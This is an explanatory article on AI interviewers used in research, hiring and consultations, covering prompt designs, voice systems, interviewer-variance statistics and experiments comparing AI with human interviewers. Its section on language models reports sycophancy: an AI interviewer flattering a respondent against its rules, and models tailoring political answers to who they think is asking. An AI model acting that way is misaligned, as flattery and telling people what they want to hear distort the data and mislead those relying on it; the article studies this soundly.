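# AI interviewers in research, hiring and value elicitation

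## What an AI interviewer is and how it works

An AI interviewer is a computer system that uses a language model to ask a person (the respondent) questions and to choose follow-up questions based on the answers. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some AI interviewers work by text in a chat window, while others hold a spoken conversation over the telephone or in a web browser. Researchers call this channel the mode of the interview.

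AI interviewers have five main uses. Social scientists use them in qualitative research to collect people's own accounts of their lives and reasons. In opinion surveys, they can add follow-up questions to a standard questionnaire, as in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026). Employers use them to screen job applicants, and public bodies use them to consult residents about a plan before deciding on it. In value elicitation, they ask people what they care about so that a decision, or an AI system, can reflect it. AI companies also run interviews, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its system Anthropic Interviewer.

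### Depth and scale

Interviews are a way to learn what nobody can observe from outside, such as what people remember, what they want and why. A standardized survey asks everyone the same questions in the same words. Most are closed questions, which respondents answer by picking from a list of options. Thousands of people can take such a survey, and because they all choose from the same options, a researcher can count and compare their answers. A semi-structured interview covers a fixed list of topics, but the interviewer chooses the probes, which are follow-up questions that ask the respondent to explain, clarify or add detail. It goes deeper than a survey, but every conversation takes a trained person's time, so samples stay small.

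*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a survey misses with three imagined people who tick the same anti-immigration answer. One has just struggled to find a flat and thinks mostly about housing. Another speaks warmly of immigrant colleagues and makes their own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. Follow-up questions reveal that the third holds a family norm without having thought much about it. A longer list of options would help only if its author had foreseen all three, and reading it might give people ideas they didn't have before.

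The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, then director of Columbia University's Office of Radio Research, wrote in *The Controversy Over Detailed Interviews* (1944) that researchers had always wanted to combine the value of detailed qualitative work with techniques that could be "managed on a mass basis". Instead, two philosophies had developed, one devoted to depth interviewing and the other content with more objective methods. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) recounts that Lazarsfeld had been invited to adjudicate a professional dispute over closed questions and open questions, which people answer in their own words. He concluded that a full research programme needs both.

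Closed questions came to dominate anyway because they cost less. Geer (1991) points out in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* that answers to open questions were harder and more expensive to code (sort into categories for counting), but that open questions had not proved to be weak measures of opinion. In 1966 the sociologist Howard Schuman proposed a compromise, the "random probe", in which interviewers ask open follow-ups of a randomly chosen subset of respondents. This cuts the cost while still allowing conclusions about the whole sample.

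An AI interviewer makes probing, or asking follow-up questions that depend on the answers, cheap enough for a researcher to do with every participant. A static interview, which asks everyone the same open questions without such probes, can already run cheaply as an ordinary web form. The AI adds the responsive probes, which Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, call the key advantage of AI interviewers over static instruments.

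### One turn of an interview

Before the interviews, the researcher writes a guide with the topics, the main questions and perhaps some sample probes. The guide comes with rules for the interviewer. Guven and colleagues told both their human interviewers and their AI to probe for more detail, ask one question at a time, reword questions that respondents misunderstood, avoid judgment and leading questions, and respect refusals. The instructions in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) fit in a single paragraph, with a limit of three follow-up questions.

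When the respondent sends a typed answer, the software adds it to the transcript. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes a simple set-up in which the software then sends the model its instructions and the entire transcript. The model returns the next question, the respondent replies, and the software sends the instructions again with the transcript, which is now two messages longer.

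In that loop, the system has to choose whether to probe further, move on or stop. A single model can make this choice implicitly when it writes its next message. *ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns psychological questionnaires into conversations and makes the choice in a separate step. A planner checks whether the answers so far address the core of the current item and are good enough to use. It then outputs "follow_up", "next" or "end", and another component words the question accordingly.

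When is one more probe worth asking? Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, put the trade-off into a formula for the usefulness of an interview:

U = αC − βL + γE

C measures how fully the answers cover the guide, with a score between 0 and 1 for each subtopic. E adds up similar scores for relevant subtopics that the respondent raised and the guide did not foresee. L is the burden on the respondent, in the simplest case the number of questions. The researcher sets the weights α, β and γ. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.1 and each question counts as one unit of burden. A probe expected to raise a subtopic's coverage from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth asking, because the gain of 0.3 exceeds the weighted burden of 0.1. A further probe expected to raise coverage only from 0.8 to 0.85 is not worth asking, because the gain is just 0.05. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar topic can raise γ to give unforeseen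 subtopics more weight, while one who has to fill in a fixed record can raise α.

SparkMe can only estimate these gains because nobody knows the answers in advance. Every few turns, it simulates several ways the conversation might continue and scores them. Most AI interviewers have no such mechanism and rely on the wording of their instructions to strike the balance.

### Neutral and leading probes

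Suppose a hospital uses an AI interviewer to ask its nurses about a new shift schedule, and one writes, "It's been harder since March." The interviewer could reply, "What has been harder since March?" This probe is neutral because it repeats the nurse's own words without suggesting an answer.

It could also reply, "Is that because the hospital hasn't hired enough staff?" This probe is leading because it suggests a cause the nurse hadn't mentioned, presumes a shortage and can be answered with just "yes". If the nurse then writes "I suppose so", the researcher cannot tell whether the nurse was already thinking about staffing or got the idea from the interviewer. An interviewer effect is the part of an answer that is due to who or what asked the question.

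Geiecke and Jaravel instruct the model not to suggest possible answers, "not even a broad theme", and give it examples of safe questions, such as "Can you offer an example?" This rule suits open questions, but with closed questions an interviewer sometimes has to repeat the options. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) describe a respondent who says "liberal" when the choices are "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal". The interviewer can ask which fits better without suggesting a new answer, because the survey already offered both. An early version of their system recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking.

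### One prompt or several components

Geiecke and Jaravel's platform is the clearest example of a design in which one model runs the whole conversation. Its system prompt, the model's instructions, first gives the model the role of a professor who specializes in qualitative methods. Next is an outline of the interview, with the topic, the exact opening question and a rough limit on the number of questions, around 30 in their examples. The prompt then lists general principles from a sociology handbook, *Qualitative Literacy*, such as asking for concrete events instead of generalities. The last part covers how to end the chat. Because the model can only produce text, it replies with only a code, "x7y8" at the end of the interview or a different one if the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic. The chat software scans every reply for these codes and shows a prepared closing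 message when it finds one.

Changing the subject of the interview means rewriting about a paragraph. The first words of each question also appear almost at once, whereas Geiecke and Jaravel cite a system of several models with a median wait of six seconds. But after the opening line, the model largely determines the wording of the questions and often their order. Geiecke and Jaravel also note that models do not consistently keep to one question per message, even when instructed to.

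AInterviewer, an open-source platform from two universities in Copenhagen, gives the model much less freedom. In *AInterviewer*, Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026) describe a guide divided into themed sections, each with main questions that the researcher has written in advance. Separate language models, which the designers call agents, handle the rest, each with its own narrow instructions.

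Classification agents answer yes-or-no questions that steer the interview. Before each main question, one checks whether the respondent has already dealt with it. Before each probe, another checks whether the respondent is refusing to answer, and after each probe a third checks whether the main question has had enough follow-ups. A reformulation agent can add a transition or make a question more specific. If someone has already mentioned using AI for writing, the agent can change a general question about AI at work to ask which writing tasks they use it for. The researcher can switch this agent off and have the main questions asked exactly as written. A probing agent writes the follow-ups, using the transcript and any sample probes in the guide.

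The platform also lets researchers test an interview guide on simulated respondents, randomly assign real respondents to different versions, and share the exact configuration with anyone who wants to repeat the study. It conducts interviews by text, and a voice version is in development.

This structure gives the researcher control. Guven and colleagues, who used the system in an experiment, wanted to be able to justify every main question in advance on theoretical and ethical grounds. Fixed main questions also make answers easier to compare. If two groups of nurses answer an identical question differently, the wording cannot be the reason. This is less certain for answers after the first one to each main question, because the probes differ from person to person. Letting the system reword main questions also makes answers somewhat less comparable, but it avoids asking people to repeat themselves.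 The single prompt may well be better for a first look at an unfamiliar subject, while a study that compares groups has more to gain from fixed main questions.

Reproducibility depends more on which model the components use than on how many components there are. A company that offers its model over the internet can update it without notice or withdraw it. Guven and colleagues warn that part of a sample may then have been interviewed by a different version or model from the rest. They ran a small open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own server, so the version stayed fixed and no outside company received the transcripts. Geiecke and Jaravel used a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which fixes the version for as long as OpenAI keeps it available.

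A prompt that works with one model may not work with another. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their GPT-4o prompt on the newer GPT-5, the interviewer drifted off the subject and asked too many probes, so they went back to GPT-4o. Even the same model can word its questions differently from one run to the next. Guven and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for yes-or-no decisions and left it at 0.7 for writing probes.

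Separate components also make it easier to find out afterwards why the system asked a particular question. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes an interviewer that adapts the difficulty of its questions to the respondent's apparent expertise. Researchers can trace how an answer affected the system's estimate of expertise and how that estimate led to the next question.

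### Voice

Automated telephone surveys are older than language models. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual kind, interactive voice response, in which a recorded question plays, the respondent presses a key, and a fixed flowchart selects the next recording. Such a system cannot probe an answer it cannot interpret.

A spoken AI interviewer usually adds speech recognition and speech synthesis to a text interviewer, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. Speech recognition turns the respondent's words into text, the language model produces the next question, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The researcher can test or replace each stage separately, but the delays add up and errors carry forward. If speech recognition transcribes a word incorrectly, the model bases its next question on the error. Transcription also loses tone of voice, so a weary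 "fine" and a cheerful one become the same text.

The alternative is a single speech model that takes in and produces audio. Some of these models can listen while they speak. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) points out that their internal stages cannot be inspected or adjusted. In 2025 Tirumala and colleagues considered such models too slow for interviews, but that autumn Wuttke and colleagues were using one, OpenAI's GPT Realtime, to interview people.

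Both kinds have to handle turn-taking. In a text chat the send button marks the end of an answer, but in speech a silence can be either the end of an answer or a pause. The most common gap between speakers in human conversation is under 0.2 seconds, according to research that Popoca Moran and colleagues cite. The two cascades in their comparison used detectors with minimum silences of 0.2 and 0.55 seconds, plus a component that judges whether the speaker has finished. A system that responds too soon cuts people off, while a long wait makes them wonder whether the connection has dropped. The system also has to keep talking when someone says "uh-huh" to show they are listening.

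Turn-taking is harder in interviews than in most phone calls because a good question gives people something to think about. In an early test by Wuttke and colleagues, some respondents felt that the interviewer interrupted while they were still thinking, so the team changed the timing. Leybzon and colleagues found the opposite problem, with the respondent and the system each waiting for the other, so the researchers programmed the system to speak after a period of inactivity.

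### Reliability and validity

A smooth conversation can still produce poor data. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is, such as whether a person gives similar answers on two occasions, whether two readers code the same transcript the same way, or whether several questions about one trait produce scores that rise and fall together. Validity is how well a measurement captures what the researcher means to measure. Qin and colleagues tested validity by comparing scores from their interviews with the same people's questionnaire scores. They tested reliability with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how strongly items correlate, which they calculated separately for the interview and questionnaire items.

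An interview can be reliable without being valid. Someone might tell an interviewer in May and again in June that they would gladly move to another city for work, just to sound ambitious. Their answers would be consistent but reveal little about their willingness to move. Predictive validity is a stricter test because it compares interview data with what the person later says, chooses or does. In this example, it would compare the answers with the person's reply to an actual job offer in another city.

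## How an interviewer can distort answers

Survey methodologists usually assume that people put many of their answers together on the spot, which gives an interviewer several chances to affect the result. The standard model, which Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski set out in 2000 and Austin and colleagues apply to AI interviews, has four stages. The respondent works out what the question means (comprehension), recalls information that seems relevant (retrieval), weighs it and settles on an answer (judgment), then fits that answer to the options on offer and may edit it before giving it (response).

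In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller proposed an account of the middle two stages. He argued that people hold many considerations, or reasons for leaning one way or the other, on a political question. They usually answer from whichever are most recent and easiest to recall, rather than from a finished opinion. The same person can therefore give different answers to the same question within one survey.

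### What a probe does at each stage

Suppose the hospital asks its nurses how often the new schedule leaves them enough rest, and one nurse wants to know whether the journey home counts as rest. The interviewer's explanation affects comprehension and may well help. Barari and colleagues cite research by Schober and Conrad in which human interviewers reduced misunderstandings when they could clarify their questions. But if an AI interviewer tells one nurse that the journey counts and another that it doesn't, the two are answering different questions. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, treats this as a threat to validity because the researcher would combine answers that measure different things.

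A probe such as "How has it affected your family?" influences what the respondent recalls. If Zaller is right, a nurse who has just talked about missing their children's bedtimes will draw on those memories when rating their work schedule as a whole. Even a neutral probe such as "Can you offer an example?" brings one particular shift to mind, perhaps an unusually bad one.

Asking for reasons acts on judgment. Austin and colleagues instructed their AI interviewer to find out why respondents held a view, how strongly they held it and whether counter-arguments might change their minds. They note that explaining an opinion could moderate it by bringing up reasons on the other side, or harden it if people look mainly for support. The order may matter too, since someone who has already ticked a box may use the interview to defend the tick. (Their experiment did find a shift in opinions, described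 in a later section.)

At the response stage, an interviewer can choose the final answer for the respondent. An early version of Leybzon and colleagues' telephone system did this when it recorded "liberal" as "somewhat liberal". AAPOR recommends checking before the survey starts that the system never makes such inferences.

Calling any of these effects a distortion assumes an undistorted answer to compare with. Austin and colleagues doubt that researchers can say whether the quick answer or the one given after an interview is the "true" attitude. Which one counts as true probably depends on the purpose. A quick answer may better predict what someone will do without much thought, while a council planning a new road might prefer residents' considered views.

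### Pleasing the interviewer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It acts mostly at the response stage, where someone who remembers not voting may still say they did. Earlier research, as summarized by Wuttke and colleagues, shows that an interviewer's presence often makes people more engaged but also more likely to give socially desirable answers.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Jon Krosnick's definition, "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". One explanation is that people see the questionnaire as an authority and think it less acceptable to contradict it.

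Barari and colleagues found signs that respondents acquiesce to an AI. Their chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked the respondent whether it had understood correctly. Respondents said yes to 92% to 96% of the chatbot's categories, depending on the question. Human coders who later sorted samples of the same answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. The gap was small for whether the economy was doing well or badly (96% against 91%) and large for people's preferred news source (93% against 61%).

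Respondents know better than any coder what they meant, so part of the gap may be the coders' mistakes. But the coders put 10% to 40% of answers under "none of the above", a category that fewer than 5% of respondents chose, so many people seem to have accepted a category that didn't fit. The effect on the overall results was limited, because the frequency of each category still correlated strongly with the frequencies in the other versions of the survey. A current model would presumably miscategorize fewer answers than the chatbot's model, which was from the GPT-3 family, but respondents could still accept the mistakes that remain.

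The interviewer's apparent identity can also affect answers. A woman might describe sexism at work differently to a man than to another woman. An AI interviewer in a text chat may have only a name, but a spoken one needs a voice, and an avatar also needs a face. *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that varied the race and gender of a virtual job interviewer. In a study that Becker (2026) reports for the Technical University of Munich, rejected applicants felt most unfairly treated when the avatar matched them in either gender or skin colour. That result concerns how people judged a decision, so it is only indirect evidence that an avatar's appearance changes what they say.

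### What a language model adds

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with or flatter the person it talks to. Training probably reinforces it, because developers commonly adjust a model to produce replies that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

In an interview, sycophancy can take the form of praise. In an early pilot with students by Wuttke and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo conducted five interviews and students conducted six. Interviewers were told not to judge answers as right or wrong, but the AI called one respondent's definition of politics "quite insightful". The AI was responsible for 67% of the violations of that rule. The human interviewers more often suggested possible answers, and were responsible for 75% of those violations. Eleven interviews are far too few for the percentages to be reliable, but they show that both problems occur.

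Praise can influence respondents' later answers by showing them which answers the interviewer likes. Anugraha and colleagues count an interviewer's remark as leading if it evaluates the respondent's answer, even if it introduces no new idea. AAPOR also warns about signs of approval or disapproval, which it considers harder to control in spoken interviews because tone can convey them too.

A model's political answers can also depend on who it thinks is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put political survey questions to six models and varied only how the asker described themselves. On the 500 questions that most divide Americans by party, when the asker gave no description, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when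 the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. In a follow-up with 30 questions and no description, the researchers asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, and the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested how models answer questions, and a model that changes its own answers may not change the questions it asks. But if sycophancy does affect its follow-up questions, the bias would differ from that of a human interviewer with strong views, who might push everyone in the same direction. Respondents reveal their politics as they talk, so a sycophantic interviewer might ask conservatives for more conservative reasons and progressives for more progressive ones. The average opinion could stay the same while the gap between the two groups grew.

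Summarizing an answer can also distort it. Interviewing guides often recommend active listening, in which the interviewer restates an answer to check it. The AI in the pilot did this more reliably than the students, who committed 94% of the violations of the active-listening rule. In an example from Wuttke and colleagues, a respondent praises having a democracy that is less corrupt than other countries and mentions the recent election in Russia. The interviewer replies that the respondent appreciates the "less corrupt system in Western democracies" and contrasts it with "less transparent elections elsewhere". The respondent hadn't mentioned transparency, and the summary replaced Russia with "elsewhere".

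The restatement is reasonable and gives the respondent a chance to object, but acquiescent respondents often don't. In this example the interviewer also went straight on to its next question, which left little opportunity for a correction. A researcher who later searches the transcripts for concerns about transparency should count only the respondents' own words and give little weight to a "yes" that follows a summary.

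### Interviewer variance

Survey researchers have studied the effects of human interviewers for decades. West and Blom's research synthesis *Explaining Interviewer Effects* covers effects on who takes part, what they answer and how interviewers process the data. A central idea is that each interviewer has an offset, a personal tendency to get slightly higher or lower answers than other interviewers would get from the same people. For example, an interviewer who sounds a little more sympathetic to complaints might hear more of them.

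The statistician Leslie Kish showed in the 1960s how much these offsets add to the uncertainty of a survey. They multiply the variance of the survey's average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of interviews per interviewer, and ρ (rho) is the intra-interviewer correlation, which measures how similar the answers given to the same interviewer are. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines define ρ as the ratio of interviewer variance to total variance, so a ρ of 0.02 means that differences between interviewers account for 2% of the variance in answers.

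The formula follows from splitting the error in the average into two parts. Let σ² be the variance of the answers, n the number of interviews and k the number of interviewers, each with the same workload, so that m = n/k. Then

variance of the average = ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The term ρσ²/k comes from the interviewers' offsets, which partly cancel when there are many interviewers. The other term comes from ordinary differences between respondents and shrinks as the number of interviews grows. Their sum is σ²/n, the variance without interviewer effects, multiplied by Kish's factor.

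Suppose 20 interviewers each conduct 50 of a survey's 1,000 interviews, and the answers have a variance of 1. If ρ, the correlation between answers collected by the same interviewer, is 0.02, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, rising from 0.001 to 0.00198. The standard error, which is the square root of that variance and measures the typical size of the error in the average, rises from about 0.032 to about 0.045. The hospital or polling company has paid for 1,000 interviews but gets the precision of about 505 independent ones.

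A ρ of 0.02 is at the high end for telephone surveys. *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects, reports that each survey's average ρ ranged from 0.002 to 0.02 across the nine surveys in Groves and Magilavy's *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*. *Bounding Interviewer Effects* (Dillon, Karlan and Udry, 2026) found strong evidence of interviewer variance in nine large household surveys, both by telephone and face to face.

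Even a small ρ matters when each interviewer does a lot of interviews. *The anchoring method* cites a huge annual US telephone survey on health, in which interviewer effects multiplied the variance of some state-level averages by 10 or more. More than 1,000 papers had used the survey's data, and a review found no evidence that a substantial proportion had accounted for interviewer effects.

### One interviewer for everyone

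If a single AI interviewer, with one model and one prompt, conducts all 1,000 interviews, and its offset comes from the same spread as those of the human interviewers, then k is 1 and the offset term is the full 0.02, because there are no other offsets to cancel it out. The variance of the average is 0.02 + 0.98/1,000, or about 0.021, so the typical error is about 0.145, more than three times the error with 20 interviewers. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that is an error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the 20 interviewers.

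Adding interviews barely reduces the typical error. It would still be about 0.141 with 100,000 interviews, because the additional respondents all talk to the same interviewer.

With 20 human interviewers, a researcher can see if one of them keeps getting higher answers than the others. If a single interviewer shifts every answer by the same amount, the researcher has no other interviewer to compare it with and cannot detect the shift from the data. The standard error, calculated in the usual way, would be about 0.031. If interviewers' shifts follow a bell curve, the resulting 95% confidence interval would contain the right average only about a third of the time.

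All this assumes that an AI's offset comes from the same spread as human offsets. The offset may be smaller, because an AI interviewer doesn't get tired or skip questions to finish early, and its designers can test the wording of its instructions before anyone takes part. With a ρ of 0.002, the bottom of Groves and Magilavy's range, the typical error with one interviewer would be only about 0.055. The offset may also be larger, for example if the model praises one kind of answer more than another.

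In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), AI recruiters ran more uniform interviews than human recruiters did. But a uniform interviewer can still shift everyone's answers in the same direction by a large amount.

The harm an offset does depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the AI makes every nurse sound slightly less satisfied, the hospital will underestimate overall satisfaction, but it can still compare the night shift with the day shift, because the offset cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The comparison fails if the interviewer treats the groups differently, as a sycophantic one might, or if the interviewer changes between groups, which can happen when a provider updates or withdraws a model partway through a study. Any difference between the groups could then come from the people or from the model.

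### Randomizing the interviewer

The offset term, ρσ²/k, shrinks only if the number of interviewers, k, grows. With AI, adding an interviewer means adding a configuration, a particular combination of model, prompt and, in spoken interviews, voice. AAPOR recommends treating each distinct configuration as an interviewer and measuring the intra-interviewer correlation. If 20 configurations had independent offsets with the same spread as before, the typical error would fall from 0.145 back to 0.045.

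The researcher should assign respondents to configurations at random. Survey methodologists call this interpenetration, and without it, a difference between the answers two interviewers get may only reflect whom they talked to. Human interviewers who work in the daytime, for instance, reach more people who don't have jobs. Random assignment is awkward and expensive when interviewers have to travel, so von Sanden and Steel developed a cheaper method that applies it to only a sample of interviewers. With an AI interviewer, the software can pick a configuration at random whenever someone opens the chat.

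An AI also has no limit on its workload, which makes individual offsets easier to detect. If two prompts each get 500 respondents, chance alone would typically make their averages differ by about 0.06. Two offsets drawn from the spread in the example would typically differ by 0.2, which a researcher would usually notice. ρ is harder to estimate because it describes the spread across many interviewers. Groves and Magilavy found such estimates unstable in surveys with 30 to 40 interviewers, and few AI studies use nearly that many configurations.

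Twenty prompts on one model all share that model's offset, so they don't act as 20 independent interviewers. Suppose the model and the prompt each contribute 0.01 to the variance of the offset. With 1,000 interviews, 20 prompts on a single model would leave a typical error of about 0.107. Four models with five different prompts each would reduce it to about 0.063.

Randomly assigning respondents to different AI interviewers can harm the data if a bad model is included just to increase the number, so it makes sense to randomize only among configurations that have passed the same tests. People may also drop out more often with one voice than another, in which case the remaining respondents are no longer comparable. *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* raises a similar issue with human interviewers, where part of what looks like an effect on answers may come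 from differences in who agreed to take part. A researcher should therefore record dropouts separately for each configuration.

No published study appears to have estimated ρ across a set of AI interviewers, and AAPOR's recommendation dates only from May 2026. Wuttke and colleagues found that the text and voice versions of their interviewer led to distinct styles of response and qualitatively different data, which is evidence that configurations can differ.

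By randomizing interviewer configurations, researchers can measure how the configurations differ, but they cannot detect a bias that all the configurations share. This is a particular worry with language models because companies train them on similar text and in similar ways, and all of them may be a little too agreeable. Human interviewers can share a bias too, for example if people try to look good in front of any interviewer. To detect a shared bias, researchers need an outside comparison, such as a static interview or a record of what respondents did.

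## Experiments comparing AI interviewers with human interviewers and fixed questions

An AI interviewer could replace either a human interviewer or a list of fixed questions. Researchers have compared it with human interviewers to see whether it collects material as good as theirs, and with fixed questions to see whether its follow-ups add anything.

Four studies give the most detail about human and AI interviewers. The earliest is a proof-of-concept student pilot by Wuttke and colleagues, who have since followed it with a larger study. The largest of the four is *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 317 homeowners answered questions about replacing windows and doors.

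| Study | Interviews | AI model | Human interviewers | Mode | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuttke and colleagues, pilot | 5 AI, 6 human | GPT-4 Turbo | Students in a survey seminar | AI by text or recorded speech, humans over Zoom | Rule violations, answer ratings, respondents' experience |
| Guven and colleagues | 20 AI, 21 human | OpenHermes 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Two people with some training | Text chat | Length, specificity, relevance |
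| Geiecke and Jaravel | 15 to 17 gradings of each type | GPT-4o, text and audio versions | Four PhD students or recent graduates | Text chat, AI voice, human face to face | Sociologists' grades |
| Deng and colleagues | 139 AI, 154 static, 24 human | GPT-5.1 | Professional market researchers | Voice | Themes, depth, customer needs, emotion, prediction |

### What the studies measure

Qualitative researchers have no agreed measure of a good interview, so each team had to choose its own. Guven and colleagues took three from the literature on qualitative methods: exposure, specificity and relevance. Exposure is the amount of contact with the respondent, measured in minutes, questions answered and characters typed. Specificity and relevance are scored from 1 to 5. Specificity runs from very vague to full of concrete detail, and relevance runs from completely off the subject to staying on it.

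Deng and colleagues counted how many themes from a list each respondent covered (breadth) and scored how far the respondent developed each one (depth), from 1 to 4. A respondent who just named cost and quality as "the two main things" scored 1. Another, who talked about the company's reputation, the warranty and the need for windows that could withstand hurricane-force winds, scored 4. GPT-4o scored each answer in five separate runs. Geiecke and Jaravel had PhD students in sociology grade the interviewers from the transcripts.

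None of these measures shows whether an answer is true. A nurse who describes one terrible night in detail, but wrongly blames it on the new shift schedule, would score well on specificity, relevance and depth. An interviewer can also raise the word count by asking the same thing twice. Expert grades reflect what sociologists regard as good interviewing, and a sociologist reading a transcript cannot see what the respondent left out. The measures are better at detecting failure, because a researcher can learn little from short, vague and off-topic answers, even if they are honest.

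Raters also disagree with each other. Guven and colleagues had two people score each answer for specificity. Their scores matched 53% of the time and were within a point of each other 94% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65, just short of the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. When two sociologists graded the same transcript for Geiecke and Jaravel, the correlation between their grades was only 0.41. Such disagreement makes a real difference between interviewers harder to detect.

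The raters generally saw no labels showing who had led each interview. *MimiTalk* (2025), which also compared human and AI interviewers, used blind analysis too. But Guven and colleagues note that their coders could have guessed who had led an interview from the style of the questions.

### Interviews by text chat

In the student pilot, answers to the AI averaged 52 words and answers to human interviewers averaged 33. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the interviewer, because respondents could either type or speak to the AI, and that choice affected length more than the interviewer did. Those who typed gave answers of about 21 words, while those who spoke throughout gave answers of about 63.

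Guven and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same chat interface for every interview. They interviewed university students in half-hour slots about times when they had needed help with their studies. Students sat in a room next to the interviewers and never saw them. On arrival, students learned whether they would chat with a person or an AI, so their expectations may have influenced how they answered.

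Students wrote about 65% more in total for the AI than for human interviewers (3,244 characters against 1,968). Their individual answers to the AI were shorter, at 112 characters against 150, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The AI got more text by asking more questions, an average of 31 against 14. The median interview lasted nearly the same time with either interviewer.

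The AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans about 39, including the time they spent reading the last answer. Over 14 questions, the wait for a human interviewer adds up to nine minutes of an average 27-minute interview. So most of the AI's advantage came from speed, which matters much less in spoken interviews. The interview guide also contributed to it by allowing up to 44 questions if the interviewer used every permitted probe, and seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that limit.

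Nearly every answer was on topic, with an average relevance of 4.9 for both kinds of interviewer. Specificity averaged 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the humans. Guven and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but with 41 interviews they could have missed one. Their confidence interval runs from a human advantage of 0.71 points to an AI advantage of 0.36, so the humans could have been ahead by half a point, a considerable gap on a five-point scale. In the student pilot, raters also scored the human-led interviews higher for specificity (3.6 against 3.1), but there were far too few interviews to be conclusive.

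The result also excludes the first day of AI interviews, when the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long passages unrelated to the subject. The researchers discarded all four AI interviews from that day, one in six of the total, and revised the system before continuing, so their comparison covers only the revised version. Researchers who set up a similar system will probably have to discard some early interviews too, unless they test it thoroughly beforehand.

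The analysis includes the four human interviews from the first day, in which students happened to give short and rather vague answers. Those interviews lower the human average and make the two groups look more alike. Without them, the human lead in specificity grows from 0.2 to about 0.33 points, and the upper end of the interval rises to 0.94. The difference still isn't significant, but the finding of "no detectable difference" is weaker than it first appears. Gårdhus and colleagues report slightly different figures from an earlier analysis of the same experiment, so their paper isn't independent evidence.

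Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all. Nobody skipped a question from a human. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less awkward, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that they got tired of its follow-up questions. Skipped questions lose data, but that may be better than getting answers people give only because refusing feels rude.

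Respondents in the student pilot also found the AI interview less interesting (2.5 against 3.9) and were less willing to repeat it (2.5 against 3.6), although their overall satisfaction was the same. Faulty audio could explain the lower ratings. Observers noted that the microphone sometimes stopped recording and that the system misheard words, and only one respondent relied mainly on speech.

### Face-to-face and professional interviewers

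Guven and colleagues acknowledge that a tie between the AI and human interviewers may not mean much, because the humans were inexperienced and worked by text chat. Expert interviewers can build trust, notice a new theme and change course, but much of this depends on tone of voice and other cues that are missing from chat. Guven and colleagues also think that leaving the usual friendly opening out of their interview guide hurt the humans more than the AI.

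Geiecke and Jaravel tested the effect of chat directly. At the London School of Economics, people with PhD-level training interviewed some respondents face to face and others by text, on subjects such as career choice and trust in government. Their AI interviewed other respondents by text or voice. Eight sociology PhD students then graded the transcripts from 1 (worst human expert) to 5 (best). They gave each transcript they read two grades, one relative to what an expert could have achieved in half an hour of text chat and the other relative to half an hour face to face.

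| Type of interview | Average grade against an expert in text chat | Average grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average has a standard error of about 0.3, so the small differences between the voice AI and the face-to-face interviewers could easily be chance. Human interviewers scored 1.3 points higher in person than by text when graded against the face-to-face standard. That difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Chat puts human interviewers at a disadvantage, and a study that uses only chat will make an AI look better by comparison. But the AI also did better when it could speak, and its voice version scored close to the face-to-face interviewers.

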